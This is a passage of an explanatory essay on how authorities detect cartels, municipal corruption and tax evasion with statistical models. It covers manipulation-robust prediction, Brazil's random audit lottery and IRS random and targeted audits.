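Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight prefer to anticipate the faking. Many lenders in Kenya use people's phone data to decide how much to lend them. The researchers built an app that collected similar data from 1,557 people, and in some weeks paid them to change a single habit, for example 3 shillings for each text sent in the evening. They varied the payments at random to estimate how hard each habit was to change.

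Björkegren and colleagues assume that the cost of faking a habit rises with the square of the change and differs between people and habits. In an August 2026 appendix, they estimate that ten extra texts a week would cost a typical participant about 2 US cents' worth of effort, and ten extra calls about 24 cents. A standard model gives weight to whatever best predicts income in honest data. Their model gives less weight to habits that are easy to fake, even if that makes it worse at predicting honest people's incomes.

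The researchers then offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Some participants received only this message, while others also saw the formula, with sliders that showed how much each change in behaviour would earn them. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports that disclosure worsened the performance of the standard rules by 23%, but that of the new ones by only 9.3%. The 9.3% figure has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, and the 2020 version of the paper put it at about 8%.

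This is unusually good evidence, because real people had a reason to cheat and the researchers knew their true incomes. A competition authority could not easily copy the method, because it can't pay cartels to imitate competition and record how much they charge. It would have to guess what faking costs them. In the 2020 simulation, a model that assumed faking was twice as costly as it really was, and ignored how faking one behaviour affects the cost of faking another, had an error of 10.8 rather than 1.9. That is worse than the error after three rounds of ordinary retraining.

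Ortner and colleagues avoid the problem by making no assumption about what it costs a cartel to fake its cover bids. Their tests rely instead on what would be unprofitable for an honest firm, which is easier to work out from economic theory. Honest firms also don't have to change their bids to pass, unlike the parents who had to buy books.

### How many cartels pass

A safe test can fail a firm only for bids that no competitive firm would make in any environment the authority considers possible. The more environments the authority allows for, the more cartels pass. If preparing a bid costs 3% of the reserve price, a competing firm might in principle lose by less than 3% every time. The rigged tender for the town's road has a gap of 3% between the winner and the nearest cover bid, so the cartel would pass the near-tie test. It would fail the missing-bids test if it kept that gap in every tender,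 but it could pass that test too by occasionally placing a cover bid just above the winner's.

Once cartels know the test, the authority should expect to catch very few of them. Ortner and colleagues prove that where a cartel persists, its members adapt until they almost always pass. A firm will not run a risk that costs more than the cartel is worth to it, so its chance of failing can be no higher than

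value of the cartel to the firm / fine + G(M)

If collusion is worth 1 million euros to a firm and the fine for failing the test is 50 million, the firm will collude only if its chance of failing is at most 2 percentage points higher than an honest firm's. A market in which every firm passes may therefore be competitive or rigged well enough to pass, so the number of firms that fail does not measure the test's value. The test helps buyers if cartels have to lower their prices to pass it, but the authority would need a good independent estimate of costs to tell whether they do.

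In return, failing a safe test is stronger evidence of collusion than being flagged by a trained model, which may wrongly flag many honest firms. Ortner and colleagues believe that a failure would give American plaintiffs the kind of fact that *Twombly* requires for a case to proceed. This is less certain than they suggest, because plaintiffs must plausibly allege an agreement, and firms that collude tacitly would also fail the test.

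### Whether to keep the method secret

Secrecy has clear short-term benefits. The Japanese letters show that firms can adapt to a test without lowering their prices, and the standard rules in Kenya worked much better when participants did not know the formula. A secret screen can also catch existing cartels, which would have time to adjust if the screen were published.

The main argument against secrecy is that it does not last. Hardt and colleagues call it "not a robust solution", because information may leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Cartel members are well placed to do this, since they know which tenders they rigged and can see which ones led to an investigation. The method can also become public after a conviction. The Swiss researchers published their See-Gaster thresholds in 2017, a year after the Commission fined the firms. Björkegren and colleagues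 add that people increasingly expect an explanation of automated decisions, and that European data protection law requires meaningful information about the logic behind them.

Keeping a test secret also weakens deterrence, because a firm cannot give up profits to pass a test it has never heard of. A general fear of screening may discourage some cartels, but it could help others if firms believe that any sudden price change will bring in the authority, as in the example with three firms.

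An authority can also reveal part of its method. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies a decision-maker that announces a set of possible rules, including the real one, and chooses the set that will make its decisions most accurate. Finding the best set is NP-hard in general, but an authority could do something simpler, such as announcing that it looks for near ties and missing bids without saying how many it tolerates.

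How much an authority reveals about a test should depend on how much profit a cartel must give up to pass it. A test based on the coefficient of variation of bids is worth keeping secret, because a cartel can change that figure without losing any profit. Publishing a safe test makes more sense if cartels can pass only by charging less. The near-tie test meets this condition in Ortner and colleagues' model, but it would not in a market where designated losers can bid above the reserve price, unless the authority also counts invalid bids.

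## Brazil's audit lottery: labels from random inspection

Safe tests avoid the problem of selective labels by doing without labels. A government can also get better labels by changing how it picks the cases it investigates. In 2003 Brazil's federal government created an anti-corruption agency, the Controladoria-Geral da União (CGU), which began to pick municipalities by public lottery and send auditors to check how they had spent federal money. The government chose a lottery because it was fair, but it also gave researchers a random sample of local corruption. By February 2015 the CGU had held 40 draws and audited more than 1,900 municipalities, some of them more than once, according to Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2016), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*

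### How the lottery worked

The first draw picked 26 municipalities, one in each state. Later draws picked 50 and then 60. The CGU held the draws alongside the national lottery and invited the press, political parties and civic groups to watch. It excluded the largest cities, at first those above 450,000 inhabitants and later those above 500,000. Ferraz and Finan (2008) report in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* that the eligible municipalities held about 73% of Brazil's population. The average chance of selection in each draw was 1.3%, and after an audit a municipality was ineligible for the next three draws.

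The CGU also chose at random which projects to audit. It listed the federal money that a municipality had received over the previous three or four years and drew inspection orders, each for one project, such as building a school or buying medicine. A team of 10 to 15 auditors then spent a week or two checking accounts, visiting building sites and talking to residents. The auditors could not add projects on their own initiative, and had to notify headquarters if they came across clear evidence of corruption outside their assigned projects.

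A lottery does not stop inspectors from misreporting. The CGU hired its auditors through a competitive examination, paid them well and sent them in teams. Ferraz and Finan found no sign that mayors with powerful allies or large campaign donations got gentler audits.

### What a random draw adds to the labels

In the earlier formula for selective labels, P(Y=1|X, D=0), the share of wrongdoing among uninvestigated cases, could not be estimated from the files. When a lottery decides who gets investigated, D is unrelated to guilt, so this share equals P(Y=1|X, D=1) apart from chance, and the audited municipalities can represent the rest.

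Ferraz and Finan (2010), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used reports on 496 municipalities from the first 11 draws and found at least one corrupt act in 79% of them. If there were 5,000 eligible municipalities and the CGU had chosen those 496 because they looked suspicious, the share of all 5,000 with corruption could be anything from 8% to 98%. Because the CGU drew the 496 by lot, the estimate is 79%, give or take about 4 points. The odds of selection differed between states, but researchers know them and can adjust for them.

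The estimate covers only eligible municipalities and federal money, and it counts only what auditors found. The corrupt municipalities averaged 2.46 corrupt violations each, or 6.7% of the items inspected, which implies that auditors inspected about 37 items in each. If 2% of a town's projects were corrupt, a random draw of 37 would miss all of them 47% of the time, compared with 2% of the time if 10% were corrupt. So the towns labeled clean include some with a little corruption, as well as any where auditors inspected a corrupt project and noticed nothing.

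### From reports to a number

An audit report lists many irregularities, and someone has to decide which count as corruption. Ferraz and Finan counted procurement fraud, diversion of funds, and paying more than the market price. For example, the municipality of São Francisco do Conde paid 5 million reais for a road that should have cost about 1 million. The contractor had no construction experience, paid another firm 1.8 million to build the road, and gave the mayor's family an apartment worth 600,000.

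Ferraz and Finan counted violations in their 2008 study, but in their later one they mainly used the share of audited money involved in corruption, which averaged 8%. Avis and colleagues read a sample of reports and put the diverted share at 30%. Brollo and co-authors (2013) found corruption in 76% of audited municipalities under a broad definition and 42% under a narrow one, which leaves out irregularities that could be bad management.

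Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025), in *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, compared three sets of human codings and found correlations of only 0.48 to 0.71 between them. Figures that the language model GPT-4 produced from the reports correlated with the human ones at 0.44 to 0.47. Part of the disagreement is over what makes an irregularity serious. According to Muço (2025), in *Measuring Corruption from Text Data*, the CGU's own staff grade an irregularity by the money the government could lose, while academics look at how criminal it is. The CGU even classed a town's failure to set up a commission against child labour as a serious irregularity.

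Muço built an index from the reports without using any labels, by combining their length, the number of photographs and irregularities, and a list of telling phrases such as "ghost firm". The index explained over 70% of the variation in human coders' violation counts where two teams had agreed to within one violation, but only 31% of the variation in the CGU's own count of severe irregularities. So even though a lottery chooses the municipalities, their labels still depend on who reads the reports.

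### Predicting corruption from budgets

Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2021), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anti-Corruption Policy*, trained a model to predict the auditors' findings from municipal accounts, which exist for every municipality, audited or not. The inputs were 797 lines of spending, revenue, assets and liabilities for each year from 2001 to 2012. The labels used Brollo and co-authors' narrow definition of corruption and covered 1,481 municipalities audited between 2003 and 2009.

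The model uses gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another and fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. The researchers divided the labelled budgets into five parts, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every part. It classified 72% of the budgets correctly, with an AUC of 0.78. In the appendix to the published article, Ash and colleagues show that the model missed 44% of the corrupt budgets and wrongly flagged 16% of the clean ones.

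As with the cartel data, a random split makes the test easier. One audit usually labels several years of a municipality's budgets, so the model may identify the town rather than detect corruption. In 2021 the researchers wrote that holding out whole municipalities gave comparable results, but the appendix to the published article reports a clear drop in performance.

| Test | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
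| Always guessing "not corrupt" | 58.0% | – |
| Budgets held out at random | 72.3% | 0.78 |
| Whole municipalities held out | 62.5% | 0.63 |
| Whole municipalities held out, census data only | 58.5% | 0.59 |

The model in the last row used only facts such as average income and the kinds of jobs people had. The accounts therefore add only a little to what a census would reveal about an unfamiliar town.

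### How much more corruption a targeted audit would find

The CGU audited about 203 municipalities a year and found corruption in 95 of them. Ash and colleagues simulated a rule that audits the same number of municipalities but picks those with the highest predicted risk, and it would find about 168 corrupt ones. The CGU could also use the rule to find the usual 95 with 111 audits. A version that audits mayors from each of the five main parties at the same rate did almost as well. The published version of the study, Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025), also reports that targeting could find almost twice as many corrupt municipalities as random audits.

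The gain would probably be smaller in towns that auditors had never visited. As the simulation is described, each of its five models seems to have scored all the audited municipalities, including those it had trained on. If the AUC were instead 0.63, as it was for unfamiliar municipalities, and the scores of corrupt and clean towns followed two bell curves of equal width, about 71% of the 203 highest-scoring towns would be corrupt. That is roughly 145 towns, still about 50% more than the lottery finds.

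A lottery is also a weak baseline. Ash and colleagues point out that experienced officials would do better than chance at choosing towns, but Brazil has no comparable data on how much better. Officials who chose the towns would also face political pressure, which is one reason to prefer a published rule.

### Corruption, or what auditors notice

The model predicts what auditors wrote down. Because towns were chosen by lottery, we can expect that auditors would have written similar reports about the towns they did not visit, but the lottery does not make the reports complete. If auditors everywhere easily spot missing school lunches but rarely spot padded consulting contracts, a model trained on their reports will detect the first kind of corruption much better than the second. More random audits by the same methods would not correct this.

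In one of several checks, Ash and colleagues counted how often each budget line came up in 2,062 audit reports. The lines that mattered more to the model came up more often, with a correlation of 0.21. They take this as a sign that the model has found activities related to corruption. But a model that had learned the auditors' habits would produce the same correlation, since the reports describe what auditors chose to write about.

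Another check uses federal grants that jump when a town's population passes certain thresholds. Brollo and co-authors found that these windfalls lead to more corruption in the audits. Predicted corruption also rises, by about four-fifths as much, even in towns that auditors never visited. This is more persuasive, but a windfall changes the budget directly, so a prediction calculated from the budget could rise even if nobody stole anything. Scrambling the grant figures did not change the result, but the money would still appear in the spending lines.

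The most direct check uses towns that the lottery picked twice. If the predictions tracked the audits perfectly, then when a town's predicted probability rose by 10 percentage points, the chance that auditors found corruption would also rise by 10. It rose by only 2.3, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The researchers attribute the weak relationship to their crude yes-or-no labels and to leaving second audits out of the training data. Both explanations are reasonable, but the result gives little support to using the model to follow one town over time.

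### If mayors learn which lines matter

The budget lines the model used most were spending on agriculture, the town's share of the rural land tax and of a tax on industrial exports, and spending on transport. None of them works as a simple warning sign. An increase of one standard deviation in agricultural spending changed the predicted probability of corruption by −25 to +58 percentage points, depending on the rest of the budget.

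A mayor could hardly game such a model by guesswork, but a mayor's accountant with a copy of it could try out changes until the score fell. Some of those changes might not require the mayor to steal any less. Recording a purchase under another heading leaves the theft untouched, much as a cartel can spread out its cover bids without lowering its price. Ash and colleagues expect publishing the model to deter corruption only where it is hard to move to another part of the budget. Even if the CGU kept the model secret, mayors could learn something from seeing which towns it picked. Ash and colleagues therefore regard their simulated gain as an upper limit on the long-run deterrent effect.

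Targeting could also weaken deterrence. Under the lottery, every eligible mayor faces about a 3.6% chance of an audit each year. If auditors visited only the 203 highest-scoring towns, a mayor with a low score would face no risk of an audit and could steal more. Ash and colleagues recommend keeping some random audits to deter these mayors and to provide new labels.

In the simulation, 86% of the targeted towns were corrupt, compared with 47% of those chosen by lot. Moving 50 of the 203 audits from the model to the lottery would reduce the number of corrupt towns found by only about 20 a year at most. It would also give the CGU an annual estimate of how common corruption is, accurate to within about 14 percentage points. Combining four years of these audits would narrow the margin to about 7 points.

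### How audits changed what mayors did

Avis and colleagues used the lottery to measure whether audits deter corruption. In later draws, some towns had already been audited and others were being audited for the first time. Chance had decided which, so a difference between the two groups should be the effect of the earlier audit. Corruption was 8% lower in the previously audited towns, and later legal action, such as a police operation or conviction, was 20% more likely. In towns with local media, having one more audited neighbouring town also reduced corruption by 7.5%.

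Voters also reacted to the reports. Ferraz and Finan compared mayors whose audits came out before the 2004 elections with those whose audits came out afterwards. Among mayors with two recorded violations, release before the election reduced the chance of re-election by 7 percentage points. But Avis and colleagues estimate that 94% of the fall in corruption came from fear of consequences other than losing votes, such as prosecution and a ruined reputation.

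The threat of an audit also reduces corruption. In May 2009 the CGU told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. According to Avis and colleagues' summary, the share of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

Audits may uncover less corruption over time because mayors steal less or because they hide it better. Avis and colleagues tested the second explanation and found no support for it. Audit data alone cannot easily rule it out, though, because auditors may miss whatever mayors have learned to hide. Ash and colleagues found that predicted corruption also fell after audits that had uncovered corruption, but a mayor who had only rearranged the accounts could produce the same fall.

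For a model trained on earlier rounds, an 8% reduction is a small problem. If the share of corrupt towns fell by the same proportion, from 42% to about 39%, the predicted probabilities would be slightly too high in towns that had already been audited. A change in the signs of corruption would be a bigger problem. In the first draws, Ferraz and Finan found that mayors who could stand for re-election stole 27% less than those in their final term. Dahis and colleagues extended the analysis to all 40 draws and found that the difference almost vanished from 2005 to 2012, perhaps because prosecutions had deterred both kinds of mayor, and returned from 2013 to 2015. A model that rated first-term mayors as lower risk based on the first draws would have been wrong to do so for those eight years.

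The budget model may have similar weaknesses. Ash and colleagues mixed all the years together before splitting the data, so they did not test whether a model trained on past budgets works on later ones. The number of expenditure lines in the accounts also grew from 43 in 2001 to 334 in 2012.

### Warning signs that need no labels

Some signs of corruption, such as tenders with a single bidder, appear directly in procurement records. In 2002 and 2003 the town of Itapetinga held 16 tenders for school lunches, and 12 of them drew only one bid. The town had advertised each tender an hour before the deadline, and the only firm to respond in time belonged to the mayor's brother. A very narrow specification is another warning sign. Caculé's tender for a sports complex required a particular quality certificate and at least 100,000 reais in capital. Only one firm qualified, and it had paid kickbacks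 to the mayor.

Such signs can identify a particular suspicious contract, whereas the budget model can only identify a town. They need no training data, but investigators still have to find out how often they accompany corruption. Random audits are well suited to this because auditors examine contracts with and without the signs.

However, the way researchers code the reports can make the check circular. In 2008 Ferraz and Finan counted a tender as corrupt if it drew fewer bids than the legal minimum, which was three for larger purchases. Under that definition, every larger purchase with a single bid is corrupt, so single bidding would appear to be an infallible warning sign. In the later study they counted such a tender as mismanagement if the town had received the goods, because a small town may have few suppliers or may advertise badly. Single bidding would then look like a much weaker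 sign, and some real favouritism would be counted as mismanagement.

A fair check needs evidence that does not depend on the number of bids, such as the price, the owner of the winning firm or payments to officials. The result would also depend on how common corruption is. If 10% of contracts were corrupt, and 60% of those drew a single bid compared with 20% of honest contracts, only a quarter of single-bid contracts would be corrupt.

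The sign is also easy to remove, because an official who needs three bids can invent two. Auditors in Brazil found tenders with bids from firms that existed only on paper, and others that listed real firms as bidders without their knowledge. The study of 73 European cartels found that rigged tenders may draw unusually many bids as well as unusually few.

### The end of the pure lottery

Dahis and colleagues report that after the 40th draw in 2015, the government changed the programme to include both random and non-random audits. Ash and colleagues note that from 2016 it began to choose some municipalities by a risk score based on earlier audits. This resembles the mixture they recommend, but it brings selective labels back into the newer reports, because towns with high scores do not represent the rest. Researchers can still use the random audits separately if they know which audits were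 random. Dahis and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out everything after the 40th draw.

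## United States tax audits: learning when inspectors chose the cases

The United States has long mixed random and targeted audits, as Brazil began to do after 2015. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, chooses most of its audits because it suspects an error and a few at random. Researchers have used the two sets of results to study what a model can learn when inspectors choose the cases.

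### Two kinds of audit

Americans calculate their own tax on a yearly return, and an audit checks whether the return is right. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) count 780,627 audits chosen on suspicion among about 148 million individual returns for 2014, or 0.53%. The IRS calls these operational audits and selects them using risk scores, simple rules and the occasional tip.

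About 70% of audits are done by post and ask for proof of a few items. If the taxpayer does not answer in time, the IRS generally disallows the item. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of postal audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers. In up to 75% of these audits, the IRS found against the taxpayer because the reply was missing or insufficient or the mail was undeliverable. A return may therefore be labelled "wrong" in the operational files only because a letter went to an old address.

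The second set of labels comes from the National Research Program. The IRS sorts returns into groups by income and credits claimed, draws some at random from each group, and weights the results so that they represent all taxpayers. Examiners check these returns almost line by line. The IRS did between 13,500 and 15,500 of these audits a year from 2010 to 2014, and they made up about 2% of audits for 2014.

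The IRS has long trained its traditional risk score, the Discriminant Function, only on random audits (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*). This leaves most of the agency's audit results unused, but there is a good reason for it.

### How a model returns to the same taxpayers

Suppose a tax office handles four kinds of return, A to D, and begins by auditing 20 of each. Each year after that, it uses all 500 of its audits on the kind with the highest error rate found so far, then updates the rates with the results. The figures are invented, and the example assumes that each year's audits find errors at exactly the true rate.

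| Kind of return | True error rate | Errors in the first 20 audits | Estimate at the start | Estimate after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 5 | 25% | 25% |
| B | 30% | 7 | 35% | 30% |
| C | 40% | 5 | 25% | 25% |
| D | 10% | 2 | 10% | 10% |

The office should be auditing C, where the true error rate is 40%, but its first 20 audits there found only five errors. A result that low happens about one time in eight. B looks best, so it gets all 500 audits, and its estimated error rate falls towards the true 30%. That is still above the 25% recorded for C, so the office never audits C again. After 2,500 audits, the office has a very precise estimate of B's error rate but no new information about the others.

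An overestimate leads to audits, which correct it, but an underestimate lasts because it keeps audits away. The office would also have little reason to suspect a problem with the model, because its audits find errors 30% of the time, compared with 25% if it picked returns at random. If taxpayers of kind D started using a new tax dodge, the office's files would not show it.

### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

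Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, who named the selective labels problem, proposed a way to evaluate a model without new investigations. Their method, contraction, uses the fact that some judges release more defendants than others. If a court assigns cases at random, each judge sees similar defendants. The analyst starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, who supplies the most outcomes, and has the model jail the riskiest of them until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. The analyst then compares how often the remaining defendants failed to appear with how often those released by the stricter judge did.

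In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and co-authors used such differences between judges to study bail in New York City. They estimated that a model could cut crime by up to about a quarter without jailing more people.

A tax return is labelled as correct or wrong only if someone audits it, so the examiner who audits the most returns is the most useful for testing a model. Suppose two examiners each receive 1,000 returns at random from the same pool. The first audits 200 and finds errors in 80, and the second audits 100 and finds errors in 50. A model then picks the 100 most suspicious of the first examiner's 200 audited returns, and 65 of them contain errors. The model's 100 picks included more returns with errors than the second examiner's 100 audits, but some of the credit belongs to the first examiner, who had already narrowed 1,000 returns to 200.

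*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the assignment of decision-makers as an instrumental variable. Its conditions include that decision-makers differ in what they decide about similar cases, and that assignment is unrelated to hidden features of the case. Another standard condition is that the decision-maker affects the recorded outcome only by deciding whether one is recorded. That is reasonable for bail, where the court notes whether a defendant turned up, whoever released them. It is doubtful for tax audits, because the examiner also writes the findings, and some examiners find more than others.

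The IRS tries to correct for those differences with detection-controlled estimation, which uses variation among examiners to estimate what they missed. The method cannot find a trick that every examiner misses. According to *Tax Gap*, a 2024 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the correction raises the estimate of tax that individuals underreported in 2014 to 2016 from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. IRS officials told GAO that they do not know whether this is too high or too low.

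Even under ideal conditions, most returns have no audit result. The busier examiner's pile has 80 known errors and 800 unaudited returns, so its error rate lies between 8% and 88%. The range for the other pile is 5% to 95%. Because the piles are alike, the true rate should lie within both ranges, but that still leaves 8% to 88%.

### Limiting what the unaudited returns can hide

Analysts who want a single number instead of a range usually assume that audited and unaudited returns with the same recorded features are equally likely to be wrong, and that every kind of return has some chance of an audit. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out both conditions and shows that the first often fails because the person deciding which returns to audit may know something that isn't in the recorded data. For example, an examiner may read a note attached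 to a return, while a model uses only the numbers. The records then support only a range.

Rambachan and co-authors take a middle course between assuming that there is no hidden difference and assuming nothing at all. The analyst states how far the error rate among unaudited returns may be from the rate among similar audited ones, and works out the range that follows. Suppose examiners audit 4% of a certain kind of return and find errors in 60% of those. Without any assumption, the overall error rate could be anywhere from 2.4% to 98.4%. If the analyst assumes that the rate among the unaudited returns is 20 to 50 percentage points lower, it lies between 10% and 40%, and the overall rate is

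0.04 × 0.60 + 0.96 × (0.10 to 0.40) = 12% to 41%

The answer is only as reliable as the assumed limits of 20 and 50 points, which usually come from judgement. The IRS is in a better position than most because it can check them with random audits. If those audits find errors in 15% of all returns of this kind, the rate among the unaudited returns must be about 13%. That is 47 points below the audited rate, just inside the assumed limits.

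### Keeping some audits for exploration

The surest remedy is to spend part of the audit budget on cases that the model would not choose. In the example with four kinds of return, suppose the office sets aside 60 of its 500 audits and spreads them evenly across the four kinds. In the first year these 60 audits find 15 errors on average, three fewer than they would have found in B. The 15 extra audits of C find six errors on average, which raises the estimate for C to 31%, slightly above the estimate for B. The office then moves most of its audits to C and finds about 191 errors a year instead of 150. With bad luck the switch would take longer.

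Henderson and colleagues tested several such strategies on real returns. They treated the random audits for each year from 2006 to 2014 as if they were the whole population, since the true result was known for every audited return. Each strategy selected 600 of more than 10,000 returns a year, and the results became available after a delay. Selection was random for the first two years, and after that a random forest predicted the extra tax owed on each return from 500 items of data. The goals were to find as much unpaid tax as possible and to estimate the average underpayment across the whole population.

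One strategy, greedy, always selected the returns with the highest predictions. Another, epsilon-greedy, also selected some returns at random. The researchers' own method, adaptive bin sampling, sorted returns into bins by predicted risk and audited the riskier bins more heavily, but gave every return a known chance of selection.

Because each return's chance of being audited is known, analysts can correct for the selection. Suppose an office audits 50 of 100 high-risk returns and finds $50,000 in unpaid tax, and audits 45 of 900 low-risk returns and finds $4,500. Each audited high-risk return represents two returns and each audited low-risk return represents 20, so the estimated total is $100,000 plus $90,000, or $190 per return across all 1,000. A simple average of the 95 audits would give about $574.

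| Strategy | Unpaid tax found | Average error in the population estimate | Spread of that error | Audits that changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Epsilon-greedy | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins, highest return | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bins, steadier version | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
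| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Surprisingly, the greedy strategy did not get stuck. It found the most money, although only its lead over random selection exceeded the margin of error. Unlike the office in the example, it used a single model for all returns, so an audit of one kind of return gave it information about others. The model's mistakes and yearly changes in the returns also led it to audit some unlikely cases. Henderson and colleagues warn that this accidental exploration may not be enough in a larger population. The test made such exploration easier, since the strategies could audit roughly 5% of the returns, about ten times the real rate.

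Greedy selection did badly at the other task, estimating the average underpayment, where it was off by 16%. The researchers favour adaptive bins because that method is right on average, and government agencies often have to produce unbiased estimates. But a single estimate from it can be far off. Combining the average error with the spread gives a typical error of about 10% for epsilon-greedy, 19% for greedy and 25% to 31% for adaptive bins. An agency that wanted one good estimate this year and could tolerate some bias would do better with epsilon-greedy.

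### If the leniency has been bought

These studies report no bribery at the IRS. But tax offices elsewhere may want to use the same methods, and each method depends on an assumption that bribery can make false.

| Method | What it assumes | How a bribe breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting for recorded features | Similar returns are equally likely to be wrong, audited or not | The examiner skips the guilty, and no file mentions the payment |
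| Comparing lenient and strict examiners | Chance assigns the returns, and the verdict does not depend on the examiner | Cheats steer their returns to an examiner they have paid, who also writes the verdict |
| Limiting hidden differences | The unaudited returns are not much worse than the audited ones | The worst returns may be among those the examiner left alone |
| Exploration | A random draw picks the case, and the audit finds the truth | The draw still works, but the examiner can write a false verdict |

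A bribe can also reverse the comparison between a model and an examiner. Suppose that the busier examiner audited 80 cheats, and the 30 most blatant paid for a clean report. The model picks out 65 of the 80, including all 30 who paid, so the files show errors for only 35 of them. The second examiner, who is honest, found 50 cheats with the same number of audits. The model's skill at finding blatant cheats would therefore lead an analyst to conclude that it is worse than the second examiner.

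The IRS's method of comparing examiners would partly correct for bribery, because it would treat a bribed examiner as one who misses a lot of errors. It would not help if most examiners took bribes. An agency that distrusts its examiners' findings has to check them, for example by having a second examiner audit the same return. But IRS officials told GAO that the agency cannot audit the same taxpayer twice to test its estimates of missed errors.

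### Any error, or the most money

Even with accurate labels, someone has to decide what the model should predict. Suppose one taxpayer is 90% likely to owe another $300, and a second is 30% likely to owe another $20,000. A model that predicts whether a return contains any error ranks the first taxpayer higher. A model that predicts the expected amount owed ranks the second higher, at $6,000 against $270. If the IRS spends $50 to audit the first taxpayer by letter and $2,000 to audit the second in person, the letter brings in $5.40 on average for each dollar spent and the visit $3. An agency that wants the best return on its budget would therefore audit the first taxpayer.

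Black and colleagues measured this effect with about 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014. They trained models on three-quarters of the audits, scored the rest, and used each model to select 0.644% of taxpayers, the average audit rate in those years. They scaled the results up to the whole country and counted only errors above $200.

| Model | What it predicts | Unpaid tax found per year | Audits that changed nothing | Cost of the audits |
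|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, similar to the IRS's traditional one | Any error | $6.1 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest | Any error | $3.1 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest | Amount owed | $10.2 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |
| Perfect knowledge | Amount owed | $29.4 billion | 0% | $0.33 billion |

The random forest trained to predict whether a return contained any error was by far the most accurate at that task, but it found half as much money as the simpler linear model. It selected nobody from the top fifth of incomes, although the random audits showed that errors become both more common and larger as income rises. Errors are easier to predict on returns with modest incomes, so the model gave those returns the highest probabilities of error. Training the same kind of model to predict the amount owed shifted audits towards high incomes and more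 than tripled the money found, but almost one in four of those audits fell on someone whose return was correct or nearly so.

Black and colleagues then replaced the limit on the number of audits with a budget of $125 million and picked the returns with the best yield per dollar. Every model chose low-income taxpayers almost exclusively, because auditing the highest earners could cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. This resembles IRS practice in 2014, when the agency audited people with incomes between about $6,700 and $26,000 at a higher rate than any richer tenth of the population. The researchers did not have the agency's models, so they can show that tight budgets would produce this pattern but not that budgets caused it at the IRS.

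### A racial gap without race in the data

The choice of target also affects groups that the model's data do not identify. The IRS does not record race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then measured the gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers in two ways.

Suppose the IRS audits 1.0% of a group of taxpayers who each have an 80% probability of being Black, and 0.4% of an equally large group whose probability is 20%. One way to estimate the racial gap in audit rates is to count each person as partly Black and partly not. This gives rates of 0.88% for Black taxpayers and 0.52% for others, a gap of 0.36 percentage points. It probably understates the true gap, because it applies each group's audit rate to both its Black and non-Black members. Another way is to draw a line through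 the two groups' rates and extend it to probabilities of 0% and 100%, which gives a gap of 1 point. This overstates the gap if people in the first group attract audits for other reasons, such as low income. If both biases are present, the true gap is between 0.36 and 1 point.

Both conditions held among the roughly 2.5 million taxpayers whom the researchers could match to voter records in North Carolina, where voters had reported their race. Nationwide in 2014, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. Results for other years between 2010 and 2018 were similar.

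Roughly 70% of the racial gap in audit rates arises because the IRS audits Black claimants of the Earned Income Tax Credit more often than other claimants. Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited, and the IRS still audited them more when it compared with others who had underpaid by similar amounts. Only about a fifth of the gap arises because Black taxpayers claim the credit more often and the IRS audits claimants heavily.

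Elzayn and colleagues used random audits to work out what other selection rules would have found. The main program for auditing people who claim tax credits looks for those who claim too much. Suppose one person hides business income and so underpays by $7,000, including $2,000 in credits they should not have received. Another wrongly claims a child and receives $3,000 too much in credits. The second person ranks higher if the score counts only credits, but lower if it counts all unpaid tax. The researchers found that the claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black, while returns from Black claimants more often appeared to break the rules on claiming children.

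When researchers simulated selecting audits by overclaimed credits, Black claimants faced more audits than other claimants. When they simulated selection by total unpaid tax, Black claimants faced fewer, and the audits uncovered more money, though each one cost more. The actual gap was larger than the difference in overclaimed credits would produce, so the choice of target explains only part of it. The researchers suggest that the data on custody and parenthood may predict errors less well for Black taxpayers, but this explanation is tentative because the IRS keeps its models confidential.

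### What random audits miss

*Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) shows that random audits do not accurately measure evasion by the very rich, although the studies above all treat them as accurate. The paper uses 105,167 random audits for 2006 to 2013, including about 12,000 of people in the top 1%. Examiners found that people across most of the income distribution had failed to report 4% to 5% of their income, compared with only 0.6% for the richest 0.01%.

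Operational audits, which target suspected evaders, show that this last figure must be too low. The IRS audited about 17% of the top 0.01% each year and recommended an average of $967 million a year in extra tax. Even if everyone it did not audit had been honest, the group would have evaded at least 1.2% of the tax it owed, but the random audits put the figure below 0.05%. The random sample includes few people this rich, so its estimate is imprecise, but Guyton and colleagues calculate that chance alone is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

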